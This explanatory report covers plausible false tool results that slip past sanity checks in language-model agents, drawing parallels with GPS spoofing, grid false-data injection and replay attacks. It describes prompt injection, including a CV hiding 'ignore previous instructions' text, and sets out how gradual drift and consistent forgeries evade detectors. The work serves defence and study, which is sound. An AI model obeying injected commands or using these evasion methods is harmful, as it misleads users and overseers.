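# Plausible False Inputs That Evade Sanity Checks in Language-Model Agents

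## How agents take in information and check it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web search, a database, a calculator or a networked thermometer. The agent's only information about current conditions comes from those tools. A plausible false input is an untrue tool result that is close enough to the expected result to pass the checks applied to it. Satellite navigation receivers have the same weakness, because they compute their position from radio signals that an attacker can counterfeit. Engineers were testing attacks on these receivers years before language-model agents came into use, and their work provides some of the evidence on when a check catches a deception.

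### The agent loop

Most agents follow a pattern known as ReAct, in which reasoning and tool use alternate. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), a paper on compressing what tools return, sets the pattern out formally. The agent starts from a task instruction *q*. At step *t* the model writes a piece of reasoning *r*ₜ and issues a tool call *a*ₜ, and the tool sends back an observation *o*ₜ. The agent appends *o*ₜ to its context, the body of material that the model works from when it produces its next words, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Leaving aside the fixed instructions, the length of the context after *t* calls is roughly

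*K*ₜ ≈ Σ (|*r*ᵢ| + |*a*ᵢ| + |*o*ᵢ|), summed over *i* = 1 to *t*,

where the bars count tokens, the word fragments in which models handle text. Search results and document extracts are long, so observations can come to fill most of the context. By then the model is working mainly from material that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, and the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation and pass the result back into the conversation. The model sees little of that operation, as a tutorial from Deno, a platform for running JavaScript programs, shows. The tutorial's example agent has a weather tool that returns the text "18°C, clear" for Tokyo. The programmer typed in that text, along with a line of weather for each of two other cities. A live weather service could have returned the same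 text, so the model can't tell from the result alone whether the weather is real.

A sensor reading, a paragraph from a web page and a database record all end up as items in one context. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a common standard for connecting tools to models, a tool result can hold text, images, audio or links to further resources. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) describes a context as a sequence of text or multimodal items and gives each an authority level. This level can help settle whose instructions take precedence, but not whether a temperature reading is correct.

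Developers often shorten tool outputs before the model gets them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for long file listings and test logs, to save space in the context. But shortening can remove details the model needs to check a claim. For example, a summary that keeps a figure but drops the page's date removes the only sign that the figure is old.

### Four sanity checks

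In an invented example used to define the checks, an agent has to convert an invoice for 10,000 euros into dollars. It looks up the exchange rate. The true rate that day is 1.14 dollars to the euro, so the correct amount is $11,400.

A format check tests whether a tool's result is the type of data the agent requested. If the agent requested a number, "Error 500", a web server's failure message, does not pass. Ordinary software can run this check without the model. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool declare an output schema, which describes the fields and data types its results must have. The protocol requires the tool's server to follow the schema, but only recommends that the software on the agent's side validate results against it. A schema that requires a number will also accept 11.4 or 1.19 when the correct value is 1.14.

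A range check tests whether a value lies within preset limits. A misplaced decimal point could produce a rate of 11.4 and turn the invoice into $114,000, but any sensible limits would exclude that rate. A rate of 1.19 would pass and make the invoice $11,900, which is $500 too much. The developer could tighten the limits to allow, for example, only a 2% move from the previous day's rate. If that rate was also near 1.14, the check would catch 1.19, which is 4.4% too high. But the software would need a reliable record of the previous day's rate, and it would also halt the agent on a day when the currency really moved by 3%.

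The model can also compare the value with its prior knowledge from training. It may well have learned that a euro is usually worth somewhat more than a dollar, which again rules out 11.4. But it has not learned today's rate, so this check is weakest on the questions for which the agent most needs the tool.

The remaining check is whether sources agree. The agent looks up the rate in a second source and gets 1.14 instead of 1.19, so at least one value is wrong, though the conflict alone does not show which. The check depends on the second source being unaffected by whoever or whatever falsified the first. If two currency sites republish the same faulty data feed, both will show 1.19, and the second lookup will make the agent more confident without giving it new evidence.

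### What counts as a plausible false input

Whether a false input is plausible or obviously wrong depends on which checks it can pass. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted three falsehoods of varying plausibility in web search results. For a question about the chancellor of Germany, the altered results gave the answer as Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, as "11", or as "Teslan Fengrave", a person who does not exist. A simple format check would stop "11". "Teslan Fengrave" has the form of a name but matches nothing a model could have learned. "Olaf Scholz" passes both checks, and it agrees with what a model learned if its training data ended while he was in office. An outdated page that was correct when written would give the same answer.

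A model can also produce a false figure itself, which researchers call hallucination. In the invoice example, the agent might skip the lookup and write 1.19. The invoice amount would be the same as if a tool had returned that figure, but no tool output would contain 1.19, so a reviewer who compared the answer with the sources would find the mistake. If a tool had supplied the false figure, this comparison would not reveal the error, because the agent would have reported its source accurately.

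Instruction injection needs more care because it reaches the agent by the same route as false data. An attacker hides a command in material that the agent will process, and the agent obeys it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases with a technique that stops the database engine from ever treating a user's data as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next token from all the text so far and does not inherently distinguish data from instructions.

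Even if no model ever again obeyed a command hidden in data, the exchange rate of 1.19 would still get through. It contains no command, and the agent treats it as data, as it is supposed to. Filters that look for suspicious phrases would not catch it either. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, make the same distinction between attacks that issue commands and attacks that present false evidence for the agent to accept of its own accord. One attack can combine the two.

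### Attackers, stale pages and broken tools

False inputs can be deliberate or accidental. The rate of 1.19 could come from an attacker who altered the page, a page that was last correct in the spring, or a tool that picks the wrong row from a table. Yang and colleagues describe several accidental sources: a search tool may compose its answer from sources that contain errors, another language model may write a faulty report on a task the agent delegated to it, and a code executor may run a program that a model wrote badly.

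Zhan and colleagues' formal description of an agent shows why it cannot tell these cases apart, however capable it is. They treat the agent as a function *A*(*q*, *e*) that takes a query *q* and an environment *e* of tool outputs and returns a response. An attacker they call the "Man-in-the-Tool" replaces *e* with an altered version *e*′ without touching the model, its internal state or its standing instructions. If a neglected web page happens to produce the same *e*′, the function has the same inputs and so returns the same response, or the same probabilities over responses if the model's output is partly random.

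The cause of a false input affects what a further check would find. An attacker who expects the agent to consult a second source may falsify that one too, whereas an outdated figure on one site does not make the same figure on another more likely unless one copied the other. Attackers also need access, which Zhan and colleagues judge to be easiest where agents find third-party tools through descriptions that anyone can write, or draw on collections to which users contribute. They place web search next, because an attacker can push a false page up the rankings, and consider closed systems that call only a fixed set of services harder to reach.

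### The grounding dilemma

Developers give agents tools largely to stop them from making things up. An agent that relies on search results rather than its own memory hallucinates less, but it is more vulnerable when those results are false. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Grounding Paradox". Grounding is the usual term for tying a model's answers to outside evidence.

Yang and colleagues measured both the risk of ignoring tools and the risk of trusting them. Without web search, 14 models correctly answered an average of 54.7% of 418 factual questions, many of which had answers that change over time. An agent that ignored its search tool would therefore get nearly half the questions wrong. In another test, six models had to retrieve a fact with one tool and use it in a calculation with another. Average accuracy was above 98% when both tools returned correct results, but fell to between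 19.8% and 26.2% when both returned plausible falsehoods. An agent that always trusts its tools would thus do very well or very badly depending on whether the results are true, which it has no direct way of knowing.

The dilemma is somewhat less strict in practice than in the formal version, where Zhan and colleagues assume an agent that can test its inputs for internal consistency but cannot query alternative sources. Many real agents can query them. In the search test by Yang and colleagues, agents could search as often as they liked and choose their own queries, though the experimenters altered those search results as well. When an independent source exists and the agent consults it, the agent can defer to outside evidence without deferring to a single page. Zhan and colleagues also argue that the way developers train models discourages them from challenging what they are given, much as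 chatbots tend to agree with their users.

### How satellite positioning works, and how it fails

The American Global Positioning System (GPS) has 31 satellites at a height of about 20,200 kilometres, according to NIST's *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, from the US standards institute. Europe's Galileo and other global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) work in much the same way. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and continuously broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver notes when each signal arrives, takes the difference from the time of sending, and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which shifts every distance by the same amount. For satellite *i* the measured distance is therefore

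*ρ*ᵢ = ‖*x* − *s*ᵢ‖ + *c·b*,

where *x* is the receiver's position, *s*ᵢ the satellite's, *c* the speed of light and *b* the error of the receiver's clock. An error of a millionth of a second adds about 300 metres. The receiver has four unknowns to find, three coordinates and the clock error, and so it needs at least four satellites. A phone or car then places the computed position on a stored road map.

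This calculation does not establish who sent the signals. The formats of civil signals are public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver. *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (2017) notes that this openness and the signals' near-perfect predictability also make them vulnerable to forgery. Genuine signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. In *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, a briefing for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Clausnitzer (2024) observed that most devices "blindly" trust the signals they receive.

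Spoofing means sending counterfeit signals that the receiver takes for genuine, so that it computes a wrong position or time. Jamming only blocks the genuine signals. The Aviation Cyber Initiative's *Best Practices for Airport GPS Disruption Resiliency* notes that jamming can be accidental or caused by a solar flare. A jammed receiver has no valid signal, and ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in a 2024 meeting paper that flight crews typically notice jamming quickly. Jamming is like a tool call that returns "Error 500", while spoofing is like one that returns a plausible but false value such as 1.19.

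A careful attacker can avoid interrupting the signal even briefly. *SPREE* (Ranganathan, Ólafsdóttir and Capkun, 2016) describes a "seamless takeover" of a ship's receiver. The attacker first transmits copies of the satellite signals, synchronised with the real ones but weaker, and nothing changes on board. The attacker then slowly raises the power until the receiver locks on to the copies. The computed position is still correct because the copies match the originals. The attacker then gradually shifts the timing of the copies, and the computed position drifts away from the true one with no loss of signal to alert the crew.

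Cryptographic signatures close part of this gap. According to *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, from the EU's space agency (EUSPA), Galileo launched Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) on 24 July 2025, the first such service to cover the whole world on a free civil signal. It adds a digital signature that lets compatible receivers verify that the navigation data came unaltered from Galileo. New trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry recording devices with this function since December 2025, but *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) reported that the vast majority of receivers did not yet support authentication.

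Galileo's signature authenticates the contents of a message, but a receiver uses the message's arrival time to calculate its distance from the satellite. An attacker can therefore record a genuine signal and replay it a moment later, making the distance wrong while the data remain authentic. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) states that the service does not prevent spoofing and announces another service to authenticate the ranging signal itself. Similarly, a bank's signature on last month's exchange rate proves that the bank published the figure, but an invoice that needs the current rate will still be wrong.

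## What theory says a consistency check can detect

The most fully developed theory of one sanity check, agreement between sources, comes from work on electric power grids. A grid's control centre estimates the state of the whole network from hundreds or thousands of meter readings. There are more meters than unknown quantities, so the readings overlap, and a false reading usually conflicts with others. In 2009 three computer scientists proved that an attacker who knows how the readings overlap can add false data without creating any conflict.

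### The false data injection result

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, began with the equation that control centres use to relate meter readings to the state of the grid:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

The list *x* contains the *n* unknown quantities, mainly voltage angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at each junction is ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference junction. The list *z* contains the *m* meter readings, and *e* contains the meters' random errors. *H* is a table with *m* rows and *n* columns that gives the effect of each unknown on each reading. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine *H*.

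The control centre looks for the estimate *x̂* that fits the readings best. If the meter errors average zero and follow a normal distribution, the solution is

*x̂* = *Pz*, with *P* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*,

where *W* gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The control centre then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between the actual readings and the readings that the estimate implies. If the size of the residual, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, is above a threshold *τ*, the software raises an alarm.

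Suppose an attacker adds a list of errors *a* to the readings and chooses them so that *a* = *Hc*, where *c* is any list of *n* numbers. The definition of *P* makes *PH* equal to the identity matrix, so *PHc* = *c*. The new estimate is therefore

*P*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*,

and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The estimate moves by exactly *c*, and the residual does not change. The false readings therefore pass at any threshold the true readings would have passed. In effect, the attacker works out what every meter would show if the grid were in a different state, and supplies those readings. Liu and colleagues found that existing detection methods, including those designed for several related errors at once, all had this weakness because they assumed that bad readings enlarge the residual.

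### An example with three meters

A small invented system has two unknowns, *x*₁ and *x*₂. One meter measures *x*₁, another measures *x*₂, and a third measures their sum. The true values are 10 and 20, so accurate meters read 10, 20 and 30. The table shows what happens when an attacker changes some of the readings.

| Readings | Estimate of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 (true) | 10 and 20 | 0 |
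| 15, 20, 30 | 13.3 and 18.3 | 2.9 |
| 15, 20, 35 | 15 and 20 | 0 |
| 15, 15, 30 | 15 and 15 | 0 |

Changing only the first meter to 15 creates a mismatch of 5, since 15 and 20 add up to 35 rather than 30. The best-fitting estimate spreads this mismatch evenly, implying readings of 13.3, 18.3 and 31.7. Each is about 1.67 away from the reported reading, so the size of the residual is √(3 × 1.67²), or about 2.9. If the attacker also raises the third meter to 35, the mismatch disappears. The added errors are then (5, 0, 5), which is *Hc* for *c* = (5, 0).

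For these three meters, the size of the residual is |*z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃| / √3. The check tests only whether the third reading equals the sum of the other two, so any readings that add up this way will pass.

Real meters have random errors, so the threshold can't be zero. Under the usual assumptions, the squared residual, measured in units of the meters' noise, follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, here just one. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the operator accepts false alarms 5% of the time, the threshold for the residual is about 1.96. A residual of 2.9 sets off the alarm. But an attacker with access only to the first meter could change its reading from 10 to 13. If the meters have no random error at that moment, the residual is 1.7, and the estimate of *x*₁ rises from 10 to 12 without an alarm. In a longer journal version of their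 paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) call attacks that exploit this tolerance "generalized" false data injection attacks.

### How many meters to protect

Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker with access to more than *m* − *n* meters can always construct an attack that leaves the residual unchanged. In the example, any two of the three meters are enough. In a large grid, an attacker can need far fewer than *m* − *n* meters, because each unknown affects only the meters near it. In their simulation of a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to put a specific error into one unknown had to compromise only 10 meters in most cases.

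The attack is still hard to carry out, because the attacker has to know the current *H*, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures and which normally only control centres hold. Many of the meters are also at guarded sites. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators may notice odd results, and that the linear equation is an approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids. However, the approximation does not seem to be the only reason the attack works. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites an experiment on a state-of-the-art control-centre estimator in which the attack produced a bias of more than 50% of the nominal value without triggering an alarm.

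Operators can defend the grid by protecting some of the meters, for example with guards or tamper-proof communications. Protecting only the third meter in the example is not enough, because the attacker can set the other two to 15 and 15, which still add up to its reading of 30. If the operator also protects the first meter, the attacker can change neither *x*₁ nor *x*₁ + *x*₂, and so cannot change *x*₂ either. Protecting any two of the three meters is enough.

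*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient for detecting these attacks in general. Such a set has as many meters as there are unknowns and determines all of them by itself, so the protected meters' rows of *H* must have rank *n*. Two meters that both measure *x*₁ would not meet this condition, since the attacker could still falsify *x*₂ and the sum. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) gives the minimum number of protected meters for a grid with *N* junctions as *N* − 1, however many meters the grid has.

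The defender therefore needs enough trustworthy readings to work out the unknowns from those readings alone. In a large grid this could mean protecting several hundred meters, so Bi and Zhang look for the cheapest way to protect the most important unknowns first. In the example, protecting only the first meter secures *x*₁ but leaves *x*₂ open to attack.

### Checks over time

A system can also compare each reading with a prediction based on earlier ones. A car's navigation software, for example, can predict the car's next position from its last estimated position, speed and heading. If the satellite position differs from the prediction by more than a threshold, the software raises an alarm. Wang, Hong and Ban (2022), in *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction*, list four common forms of false position: a single jump, a burst of extra noise, a constant offset and a gradual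 drift. A large jump or the start of a large constant offset produces a large gap at once, but a gradual drift may never produce one.

Suppose the threshold is 3 metres and an attacker shifts the reported position sideways by another metre each second. If the software accepts each reading and bases its next prediction on it, each reading is only 1 metre from the prediction and the alarm never sounds. After a minute the position is 60 metres wrong.

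Most navigation software moves its estimate only a fraction *K* of the way from the prediction to the reading. If the readings drift by 1 metre per second, the gap between prediction and reading grows until it settles at 1/*K* metres. With *K* = 0.5 it settles at 2 metres, below the 3-metre threshold, and after a minute the estimate is 59 metres wrong. With *K* = 0.2 the gap passes 3 metres in the fifth second and the alarm sounds. But the attacker can slow the drift to half a metre per second, which keeps the gap to at most 2.5 metres and still makes the estimate 28 metres wrong after a minute. The threshold limits undetected drift to *K* times the threshold per second, but it does not limit the total error.

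The drift can also grow exponentially. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, describe an offset *φ*ₖ = *γδ*ᵏ, where *k* counts the readings. With *γ* = 0.1 metres, *δ* = 1.1 and one reading per second, the offset is 0.26 metres after ten seconds and about 30 metres after a minute, but it never grows by as much as 3 metres in one second in that minute. The larger steps come after the false readings have already corrupted the estimate.

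Lowering the threshold would catch smaller drifts but also produce more false alarms. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test instead adds up the gaps over many readings. In a simple version, the software subtracts an allowance for ordinary noise from each gap and keeps a running total that never falls below zero. With an allowance of 0.5 metres and an alarm level of 10 metres, a constant gap of 1 metre sets off the alarm in the 21st second. A constant gap of 0.5 metres never sets it off, so a drift that slow can still put the position 30 metres out in a minute. When Chen and colleagues added false offsets to vehicles' GPS data, a CUSUM detector flagged 95% of the falsified readings when the offset was constant and 85% when it grew.

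Wang and colleagues point out that both kinds of test rely on predictions that depend on earlier readings, which may already be false. If the software also estimates its speed from the satellite positions, it may treat the drift as real movement and predict that it will continue. In *False data injection attacks in control systems*, Mo and Sinopoli (2010) analysed a similar problem in automatic control, where an attacker who has compromised some sensors designs false readings that destabilise the system without triggering its failure detector.

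Wang and colleagues propose secured roadside transmitters that give passing vehicles a second, independent position. If this position were always available and exact, a threshold of 3 metres would limit the total error to 3 metres, however slowly the attacker introduced it. If it were available only every ten seconds, a drift of 1 metre per second could reach 10 metres before the next comparison exposed it.

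### How much a passed check is worth

Bayes' rule gives the general form of these results. Let *p* be the share of inputs that are false before the check, *g* the share of genuine inputs that pass, and *f* the share of false inputs that pass. The probability that an input is false after it has passed is

P(false | pass) = *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*g*).

If 100 of 10,000 inputs are false and a check passes 95% of genuine inputs, 9,405 of the 9,900 genuine inputs pass. If only 5% of the false inputs pass, 5 of the 9,410 accepted inputs are false, or about 0.05%, which is nearly a twentyfold reduction from the original 1%. If the false inputs are plausible enough for 90% of them to pass, 90 of the 9,495 accepted inputs are false, or about 0.95%, which is hardly better than the original 1%.

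Alarms also become less informative when the fakes are plausible. The check rejects 495 genuine inputs in both cases. When the fakes are crude, it also rejects 95 of them, so about one alarm in six is justified. When they are plausible, it rejects only 10, so about one alarm in fifty is justified. An operator who sees mostly false alarms has reason to start ignoring them.

Adding more checks of the same quality is a poor remedy. Suppose an input must pass ten checks, each of which passes 95% of genuine inputs and 90% of false ones. Even if their results are statistically independent, the chance that an accepted input is false falls only from 1% to about 0.6%, and together the checks reject 40% of genuine inputs. If the checks all rely on the same source, the improvement is smaller.

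The false data injection attack is the limiting case. Readings altered by *Hc* produce the same residual as the original readings, so they pass at the same rate. Then *f* = *g* and the formula returns *p*, so a pass gives no information about whether this attack is under way.

The calculation depends on *f*, which an attacker can change. A developer might measure that 5% of known fakes pass a check, but an attacker who learns how the check works will send the kind of fake that passes.

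### The cost of keeping a falsehood consistent

An optimistic reply is that deception becomes harder the more questions the target asks. True answers are already consistent with one another, but a deceiver has to make each new false answer fit all the previous ones. A target that keeps asking will therefore eventually find a contradiction.

The three-meter example gives this argument some support. If the operator adds a fourth meter that measures *x*₁ − *x*₂, the attacker has to change at least three readings to stay undetected, up from two. Protecting a few well-chosen meters has a similar effect. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* sets out which ones to protect so that an attacker has to alter at least a chosen number of readings. Both measures make an undetected attack harder even when the operator can't protect *N* − 1 meters.

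The agent converting the invoice in the previous section could use the same method. If a euro costs 0.86 pounds and a pound costs 1.33 dollars, a euro should cost about 1.14 dollars. An attacker who wants the agent to accept 1.19 also has to falsify one of the other two rates, for example by raising the pound to 1.38 dollars. If the agent takes the three rates from unrelated providers, the attacker needs access to at least two of them.

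But the argument fails if the attacker can alter every answer from one point of access. Software that intercepts all the meter data on its way to the control centre can calculate *Hc* for a thousand meters almost as easily as for three. Zhan and colleagues' "Man-in-the-Tool" has this kind of access. Asking more questions gives the attacker more work only if the attacker cannot automate the answers.

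A consistency check also fails for facts that have few connections to anything else. If a forged email gives a new bank account number for a supplier, no address, date or exchange rate implies what the number should be, so the forger has nothing else to keep consistent. To verify the number, the agent would have to ask the supplier through a channel that the forger does not control. The check also fails when a claim has consequences that the target has no practical way to observe. For example, the seller of a useless medicine relies on the buyer being unable to run a clinical trial.

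Even where a contradiction exists, the agent has to look for it and take it seriously. Each extra question takes time and money, and a check that tolerates ordinary errors will also tolerate small contradictions. The argument is strongest when the false claim affects many things the agent can observe, and when some of those observations come through channels the deceiver cannot reach.

### Active tests

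Every check so far is passive, in that the system analyses the readings it receives. In an active test, the system takes an action that an attacker cannot predict and looks for the effect in its sensor readings.

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed such a test in 2009 as a defence against replay attacks, in which an attacker records normal sensor readings and plays them back while sabotaging the equipment. Replayed readings can pass a passive check because they came from the same equipment in normal operation. In a *TRUST Security Seminar* talk, Sinopoli compared the attack to intruders replaying old security video during a break-in. The Stuxnet malware used replayed readings to help hide its attacks on uranium centrifuges in Iran, according to *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues.

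In Mo and Sinopoli's test, the controller adds a small, secret random signal, often called a watermark, to its usual commands. For example, a controller might vary the flow into a water tank by +1, −1, −1 and +1 units in four successive steps. In an idealised tank with a noiseless flow sensor, the genuine readings vary by the same amounts. Multiplying each secret change by the matching change in the readings and adding the results gives 4. If an attacker replays readings from an hour earlier, those readings reflect an earlier secret signal, perhaps +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the same calculation gives 0. Real sensors are noisy, so the controller needs many more steps before the difference is clear.

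The test makes control worse for as long as it runs, because the controller deliberately departs from its best command. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a system of four linked water tanks with two pumps. In one version, with a false alarm rate of 5%, the watermark raised a combined measure of deviation from the target and control effort by 30%. A larger watermark makes replays easier to detect but disturbs the tanks more.

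A successful test shows that the readings respond to what the system is doing now, but not that they are accurate. An attacker who can alter live readings could add 5 units to every genuine measurement of the tank's water level, and the readings would still respond to the secret signal. Weerakkody and colleagues confirm that the watermark fails against false data injection when the bias does not depend on the controller's commands. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* similarly concludes that the scheme catches attackers who only eavesdrop but misses those who infer how the system works. However, Weerakkody and colleagues note that under certain attack strategies a watermark can expose even an attacker who knows the model.

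A stronger proposed test, the "moving target", adds a subsystem whose behaviour depends on the main system and changes at random in a way that only the defender knows. Extra sensors measure the subsystem. An attacker who falsifies the main readings must also produce matching false readings for the subsystem, without knowing its current rules. In a simulation on the water tanks, an attacker who knew the rules stayed hidden, but one who knew only the probability distribution the defender drew them from was easy to detect.

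A language-model agent can use an active test only where its actions affect what it measures. An agent that controls a heater can switch it on at a random moment and check whether the thermometer reading rises. An agent that looks up an exchange rate can't run this kind of test, because its actions don't affect the rate.

### Which assumptions do not carry over to language models

The grid proofs assume a known linear model, *H*, which specifies exactly how each meter should respond to each unknown, so software can calculate a residual and compare it with a threshold. Nobody can write down an *H* for the claims on a set of web pages. In a few cases, such as the three exchange rates, an agent can use an exact relation, but it usually has only the language model's impression of whether two statements are consistent. The number of unknowns is also unclear, so the rule about protecting *n* independent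 meters does not determine how many sources an agent must secure.

For the same reason, the proof that an attack is undetectable does not transfer directly either. It applies only to alarms based on the residual. A grid operator may notice something that the residual leaves out, and a language model may notice an odd date or an unusual web address that no numerical check would consider. Experiments are needed to show how often models notice such details, but a model still cannot distinguish between situations that give it identical inputs.

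The theory also assumes known noise. The chi-squared threshold gives a predictable false alarm rate because the meters' errors are independent, follow a normal distribution and have known variances. Errors on web pages are often not independent, and no one knows their distribution. A developer can still choose how readily an agent flags an input, but has to measure the false alarm rate instead of calculating it.

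The remaining assumption is about what the attacker knows. To stay hidden with certainty, someone attacking a grid needs *H*, or enough recorded readings to infer how they are related. An agent can be attacked with just a plausible value, such as a euro at 1.19 dollars. If the agent runs on a commercially available model, the attacker can also buy access to it and test several versions of the false page beforehand. The attacker is still less certain of staying hidden than one who knows *H*, because a language model may accept a page in one run and flag it in the next.

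## Experiments with false positions and sensor readings

Researchers have tested plausible false positions on a yacht out of sight of land, on drivers who followed a navigation app and could see the road, and on a self-driving taxi service's positioning software, which had a laser scanner and a detailed map. Fewer false positions would pass when the target had more to check them against, but the researchers found some that passed in each case.

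### A yacht in the Mediterranean

In June 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin took control of the satellite navigation of the *White Rose*, a 65-metre yacht on its way from Monaco to Rhodes. According to MarineLink's *GPS Spoofing and the Potential Perils to Ships at Sea*, the team was on board with the owner's permission. About 30 miles off southern Italy, it transmitted false GPS signals slightly stronger than the genuine ones, then altered them to slowly shift the yacht's reported position. UT Austin said the aim was to measure how hard such an attack is at sea and how easily the sensors in the ship's command room could identify it.

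A ship's log usually measures speed through the water, and its compass gives the heading, but neither shows how the water itself is moving. If the ship heads east and its satellite position slips slowly south, the crew can attribute the drift to a current. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, found that an attacker can disguise a deception as the effect of slowly changing ocean currents. A false drift of half a knot, for example, would make the reported position wrong by about 900 metres in an hour. If the crew steers north to cancel the false southward drift, the display shows the ship back on its track while the real ship is north of it.

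The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* notes that the captain and crew knew about the trial in advance, yet the changes in course were too subtle for them to detect. A crew with no warning would presumably do no better. But the team tested only one yacht, working on board with the owner's consent. The trial shows that the attack can succeed, but it doesn't show how often a crew would catch it or how easily an outsider could place a transmitter.

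### Choosing a false position that fits the roads

Drivers have more ways to notice a false position than a crew at sea. If their reported position jumps to a random place, the navigation app may tell them to turn left in the middle of a motorway. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) looked for false positions that avoid such contradictions between the app's directions and the road.

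Their method exploits the app's route planning. Suppose a driver is at A and wants to reach D. The attacker makes the phone report a nearby position, B, so the app plans a route from B to D and reads out the turns. The driver makes those turns starting from A and arrives at C instead. If the app's route goes 300 metres, turns right, goes another 500 metres and turns left, the attacker needs a right turn about 300 metres ahead of the real car and a left turn about 500 metres after that, so that the driver can follow each instruction when it comes.

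Software can search a public road map for false positions that meet this condition. Zeng and colleagues limited B to within 400 metres of A, because GPS errors of that size are common in city driving. They also let each stretch of road differ in length by up to 20% from the one on the app's map. At city speeds, this makes the displayed speed wrong by 5 or 6 miles per hour, an error they assumed a driver would not notice.

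They ran the search on records of 600 real taxi trips, half in Manhattan and half in Boston. It found at least one usable false route for every trip, and 335 on average. When the attacker could shift the position a second time during the drive, the average rose to about 3,500. For 599 of the 600 trips, at least one of the routes took the car the wrong way along a one-way road or carriageway.

Sending the driver to a particular place was harder. Zeng and colleagues divided the area around each Manhattan trip into squares with sides of 500 metres. An attacker could typically reach about 70% of the squares within 500 metres of the original route, but only about 20% of those within 2 kilometres. Manhattan's regular grid made it easier to find long matching routes, while Boston's dense, irregular streets allowed a more precise choice of nearby destinations. Zeng and colleagues expect the attack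 to work less well in suburbs and rural areas, which have fewer roads.

The taxi trips averaged only 0.9 kilometres in Manhattan and 2 kilometres in Boston, and the simulation assumed that drivers obeyed every instruction. Two of the researchers also tested the method in real time on their own car. They had a permit from the local radio authority in China, drove in a suburb after midnight, and kept the signal too weak to affect other vehicles. One drove exactly as Google Maps instructed while the other ran the attack from the back seat. On the two routes they tested, the car ended up 2.1 and 2.5 kilometres from its original destination. The false instructions arrived in time for each turn, but the driver knew about the attack, so the test could not show whether an ordinary driver would have become suspicious.

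### What forty drivers noticed

Zeng and colleagues could not safely deceive people in real traffic, so they built a driving simulator from a commercial truck-driving game. They recruited 20 people in the United States and 20 in China and told them the study was testing the software's usability. Each participant had to deliver a package in a simulated Budapest, using Google Maps on a real phone that received false positions. Participants repeated the delivery up to four times, starting on a rainy night and ending on a clear day, so that the deception became easier to spot. The researchers also introduced an obvious discrepancy by choosing a route that took the driver onto a motorway, while the route on the phone used only local roads.

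Two of the 40 participants noticed that the navigation was wrong. One realised on the first drive that he was on a motorway while the phone showed a local road. On the second drive, the other passed a petrol station that was missing from the map, then checked the street signs and found that the names didn't match the map either. The other 38 participants followed the app to the wrong destination all four times.

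Almost all participants noticed that the phone lost its signal for about 30 seconds at the start of the attack. They kept driving and went back to following the app when the signal returned. In interviews afterwards, 95% said they had experienced GPS faults in real life, such as lost signals or wrong positions. The interruption was a sign of the attack, but it looked like a fault they already knew.

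The participants' habits also help explain the result. Among the Americans, 68% said they relied on voice instructions, 58% on visual elements such as road shapes and arrows, and 32% on text such as street names. The false route's voice instructions and road shapes were consistent with the real streets, and its errors were mainly in the street names, which the fewest drivers said they used.

Two of the 40 participants noticed, which is 5%, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 17%. All the participants drove the same route, steering with a keyboard and mouse, and one remarked that in a simulator "you are afraid of nothing". Hungarian street names may also have been harder for them to compare than names in their own language. But half of them had a background in computer science, and Zeng and colleagues argue that the general public could be easier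 to deceive. The result applies to unfamiliar places. In familiar areas, drivers can check the navigation against their own memory, and the Americans rated their use of GPS navigation lower there, at 4.55 on a ten-point scale compared with 7.85 in unfamiliar areas.

### Motion sensors and look-alike streets

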